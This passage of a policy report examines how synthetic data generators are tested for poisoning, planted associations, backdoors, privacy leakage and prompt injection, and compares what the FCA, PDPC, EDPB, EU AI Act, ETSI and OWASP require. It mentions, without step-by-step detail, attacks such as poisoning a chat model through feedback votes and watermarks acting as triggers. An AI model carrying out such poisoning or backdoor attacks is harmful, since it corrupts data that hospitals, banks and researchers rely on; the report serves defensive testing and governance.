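The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a general collection of attacks and defences, comes closest to covering both problems. The OWASP AI Exchange table of tools lists it as testing for model poisoning and membership inference, but not for poisoned training data. The tasks listed are classification, object detection and speech recognition, so a team would have to adapt it for a generator.

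For now, a team has to combine a privacy tool with its own poisoning tests. It should also test each tool on data for which the correct answer is known. An earlier version of the AuditLock software used a variance term that was a quarter of the correct size. In simulated coin tosses, its 95 percent intervals missed the true value in 18.6 percent of runs instead of at most 5 percent.

### Tests by type of release

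| Test | One dataset | Query access | Model weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Records, settings and base model | The same, plus feedback | The same, plus the released file | Published advice, with inferred sample sizes |
| Planted poison | Before the first release | Before launch | Before release | Inference |
| Marginals and associations | The exact table | Samples for common requests | Samples from the model | Published measures, with inferred thresholds |
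| Reading samples | The exact dataset | Separate samples by topic | Samples by topic | Inference |
| Backdoor scan | If the provider or base model is not fully trusted | Yes | Yes, with full access | Published methods |
| Leakage attacks | Data audit | Interface attacks and model audit | Model audit | Published practice |
| Hostile inputs | If the generator reads untrusted material | Yes, with filters on | Yes, with filters off | Published for prompts, inferred for biased examples |
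| Downstream model | Likely uses of the table | Main customer uses | Main expected uses | Published for usefulness, inferred for planted behaviour |

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends repeating prompt-injection tests regularly and updating the attacks they use. The other tests need repeating when something they depend on changes. The following schedule is mostly an inference from what each test covers.

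| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New records or a new supplier | Source checks, associations and leakage attacks |
| Retraining, fine-tuning or editing the model | All tests of the model and its output |
| Another dataset from the same model | Associations, sample reading and the data audit, including combined leakage |
| A new prompt, filter, tool or database permission | Hostile inputs |
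| A move from one dataset to query access, or from query access to weights | Every test listed for the new type of release |
| A newly published attack | The matching test, on every model still in use |

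## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Few official texts are about synthetic data, and these deal mostly with privacy. General texts on AI security cover poisoning and hostile input, but most leave the choice of tests to the developer.

The texts also differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it covers. Official guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what it considers good practice. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, and expert advice is not legally binding.

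### Advice about synthetic data

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, brought together experts from banks, universities, software vendors and other regulators in its Synthetic Data Expert Group. The group's report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), is expert advice and, according to its disclaimer, should not be treated as FCA guidance or a sign of future policy.

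The group suggests "stage gates", points where a project stops until it meets preset thresholds. Before testing begins, the team confirms that the method suits the project's purpose and includes the intended privacy and fairness measures. Before production, it confirms that the synthetic data improve the model without adding unintended risks. The group recommends several privacy metrics, red teaming with simulated attacks such as membership inference, and independent reviewers where feasible. It doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or what result counts as a pass.

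The group never mentions poisoning or hostile inputs, though some of its advice would help against them. Members have seen models trained on synthetic data rely too heavily on a few features, which they treat as a sign of poor data. A planted association could have the same effect. They also note that a firm may add bias on purpose, for example by generating extra fraud cases to train a fraud detector. If the firm doesn't record that it did this, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the bias was a design choice or the result of poisoning.

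De Wilde and colleagues mention poisoning by name in their recommendations for the United Nations University. They ask for encryption, access controls, source validation and continuous monitoring for anomalies, but they don't describe a test. They focus on tampering with synthetic datasets, so they say little about generators trained on poisoned records. The recommendations are expert advice and don't necessarily reflect the university's official policy.

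They also want synthetic data to carry a watermark that discloses its origin. A watermark would help investigators trace a bad source, but *Homeopathic Learning* warns that a tag unique to one source might act as a trigger. A developer could check the watermark and then remove it before training.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* in 2024 and revised it in July 2026. The guide sets out five steps for synthetic tables: know the data, prepare them, generate the synthetic version, assess the risk of re-identification and manage the remaining risk. The assessment simulates attacks that try to establish whether a person's record was in the source data or to infer unknown attributes. For text and images, the PDPC advises organisations to consider hiring experts.

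The PDPC's guide cites a maximum risk of 0.09, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use for anonymised clinical data, but it sets no universal pass mark. A risk of 0.09 is roughly the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11. The PDPC warns that the calculation for synthetic data is very different. A few people could also face a much higher risk even if the average is below 0.09.

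None of the guide's five steps covers poisoning, but its controls would still make poisoning harder because they restrict access to the source data and the generator and log who uses them. GovTech's *Challenges And Risks in Synthetic Data* also doesn't list poisoning among its five main challenges, which include disinformation, bias and the difficulty of applying differential privacy. GovTech doesn't present the list as exhaustive.

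### Europe's draft test for anonymous data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data, so it applies to a synthetic table only if the table is not anonymous. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) is a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

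The draft has three criteria for anonymous data. No combination of values should single out one person's record, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from the data. Data that meet all three can safely count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

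The EDPB discusses synthetic data under the third criterion because an attacker can query the data with known facts about someone to learn new ones. It lists membership inference under the same criterion. To decide whether an inference depends on a person's record, a tester can produce the data once with the record and once without it. If the inference works only on the data produced with the record, it counts against anonymity.

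Most generators are random, so comparing a single pair of tables proves little. Suppose a hospital trains 100 generators with a patient's record and 100 without it, and an attacker infers her diagnosis from 60 tables in the first group and 20 in the second. The inference is three times as likely with her record, which corresponds to an ε of at least ln(3), or about 1.1, before allowing for sampling error. The draft doesn't settle such a case, because its test, given in a footnote, is whether the data lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, with no numerical threshold.

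The draft is clearer that a low average risk is not enough. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can succeed by exposing one person. But the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. In the EDPB's example, someone infers salaries from a staff dataset but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack fails. This supports measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

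Before the draft appeared, Ganev and De Cristofaro matched Europe's older criteria to particular attacks: singling out to differencing attacks (comparing outputs to isolate one person), linkability to membership inference, and inference to attribute inference. They conclude that similarity metrics such as distance to the closest record are unlikely to satisfy regulators, while differential privacy could in the right context. The EDPB puts membership inference under a different criterion, so a team should organise its tests by attack and then map the results to whichever legal scheme applies.

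Singapore's PDPC recommends contracts that forbid recipients from re-identifying people. The EU's EDPB accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties may change or ignore them.

The GDPR also covers some poisoning. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration, so a clerk who secretly changed real patients' diagnoses would cause one. Adding invented patients is less clearly a breach, since those records don't describe real people. The GDPR doesn't cover the hospital's synthetic table if the table is anonymous, even if it contains a false and dangerous finding about a drug.

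### General rules on AI security

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct law on poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't specify a poisoning rate to test or a maximum attack success rate.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

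Whether a synthetic data generator is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and making synthetic data isn't enough by itself. If a bank trains a credit-scoring model on synthetic applicants, the scoring model is likely to be high-risk, and poison in the synthetic data would threaten its training set. A hospital that gives researchers a synthetic table for a statistical study may have no duty under Article 15.

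The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets out more detailed requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard builds on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025 (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard covers generative AI but isn't designed for academic systems that nobody will deploy.

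The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several provisions bear directly on generators:

- Developers shall security-test every model before releasing it, and should use independent testers.
- Threat modelling should cover data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from outputs) and membership inference.
- Developers shall check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback.
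- Anyone planning to use a released model shall run its evaluations again.
- Developers shall record where public training data came from and publish hashes of the model components they share.

The requirement to recheck data after feedback would cover the attack in which Hillel and colleagues poisoned a chat model through votes. ETSI expects developers to discover poison after training, if at all. They can then use the record of public sources to check whether a bad page was in their data. Operators should also be able to restore a known good version of the system. A hospital that followed the PDPC's advice to delete old data and models would need to time the deletion carefully to avoid losing the version it needed to restore.

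Even the ETSI standard's "shall" requirements bind only organisations that have agreed to follow it. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that meeting the standard proves compliance with Article 15.

The American texts are voluntary too. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and defences without setting a pass mark. NIST's guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, finalised in March 2025, help a buyer question a vendor's privacy claim but not find a planted association.

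The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a project on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, and another that gives an overview of synthetic data, ISO/IEC TR 42103. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, and ISO/IEC TR 42103 is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements. Neither certifies that a generator has not been poisoned.

### Which attacks get a test?

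Texts about synthetic data cover privacy attacks in much more detail than poisoning. The OWASP AI Exchange has the most detailed procedure for hostile input, with nine steps for prompt injection, but it gives much less detail on poisoning. It includes model poisoning in its list of key threats to predictive AI but not in the matching list for generative AI, although it urges readers to consult its full catalogue of threats.

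| Text | Force in December 2026 | Leaks | Poisoning | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Synthetic Data Expert Group | Expert advice | Simulated attacks | Absent | Absent |
| De Wilde and colleagues | Expert advice | Named as a risk | General controls | Absent |
| PDPC | Official guidance | Simulated attacks and example thresholds | Absent from the five steps | Absent from the five steps |
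| EDPB | Draft official guidance | Three criteria and a comparison with and without a record | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | General duty | General duty | General duty |
| ETSI | Voluntary standard | Threat modelling and checks on outputs | Threat modelling, data checks and source records | Checks on inputs |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Community guidance | Attempts to extract data through prompts | Performance checks and a test for document collections | Nine-step procedure |

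One reason for the imbalance is that regulators already have a question to answer under privacy law, which is whether someone can learn about a person from these data. A tester can check this by comparing results with and without that person's record. There is no equally simple comparison for poisoning, because the tester first has to know what the uncorrupted data would have shown.

### Who is responsible when a provider generates the data?

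Privacy law has the clearest requirements for the hospital example. If the company follows the hospital's instructions when it trains the generator, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the records, and the company is its processor. The EDPB would judge from the hospital's position whether the records are personal data, so they would still be personal data when the company holds them, even if the hospital had removed the names and the company couldn't identify anyone. Both parties must protect the records, and the company must tell the hospital about a breach.

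If the company uses the records for its own purposes, such as improving a generator it sells to other customers, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The researchers are independent of the hospital, so they would assess from their own position whether the table is personal data. It could be anonymous for them and still be personal data for the hospital.

Security standards divide the work differently. In ETSI's terms, the hospital is a data custodian, which controls the data's permissions and integrity, and the company is a developer and perhaps also a system operator. The company has to test the generator, and a hospital that deploys it has to investigate the company before relying on it. Researchers who train a model on the table also become developers and have to check their data, although they can't compare it with the real records.

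In the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For a credit-scoring system, that could be the bank or its software supplier, while the company that generated the training data might be only a supplier. Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services and components. It is debatable whether a finished synthetic dataset counts as one of these, so a buyer should ask by contract for the information such an agreement would cover.

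The contract matters because each party can do tests that the other can't. The hospital can keep a trusted sample that the company never sees, while only the company may be able to scan the model or attack its parameters. The FCA Synthetic Data Expert Group recommends clear contracts on ownership and oversight, and the PDPC suggests requiring assurance from a provider that assesses its own risks. That assurance would be weak evidence if the attacker worked for the provider. A better contract would let the hospital commission an independent test, require the company to keep training logs, and state who pays to retrain the generator and warn recipients if someone finds poison later.

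### A separate standard or general rules?

There is some demand for rules written for synthetic data. When the FCA asked the industry about synthetic data in 2022, 31 percent of respondents said the regulator should produce guidelines, standards or governance frameworks. The FCA Synthetic Data Expert Group notes that the consultation hadn't explicitly asked about this. Momha (2026), in *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data*, argues for amending existing legal frameworks to treat synthetic data as a distinct category. Each dataset would come with a label describing its generator, assumptions, limitations, test results and version. The proposed tests cover quality, usefulness and bias, but not poisoning.

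The best argument for adding sector-specific standards is that a poisoning test depends on knowing which errors matter. A general standard can require developers to check associations, but it can't set the tolerable error in the readmission rate for patients on a particular drug. Medical experts could set that limit, and banking experts could set one for default rates. A standard could also explain how each organisation should draw up a private list of associations to check.

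General rules have practical advantages. A hospital and a bank may start from the same downloaded model, and both need to verify the file, restrict access and record changes. Separate standards for each sector would repeat those requirements and could become inconsistent. They also take time to write. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the necessary standards first. Meanwhile, attacks keep changing, and the ETSI standard still refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which was replaced in 2025.

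Guides to synthetic data have so far concentrated on privacy, while more general texts require developers to consider poisoning. A new standard that only expanded the synthetic data guides could therefore omit poisoning too. It would make more sense to keep general rules for access, model files and records of origin, and add short documents for each sector on which relationships in the data to check and how much error to accept.

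Even without an agreed pass mark, regulators could ask developers to report the lowest poisoning rate their checks reliably detect, the kinds of poison they planted in their tests, and the number of trials they ran. Buyers could then compare generators, and developers who had never run such a test would have to disclose that.
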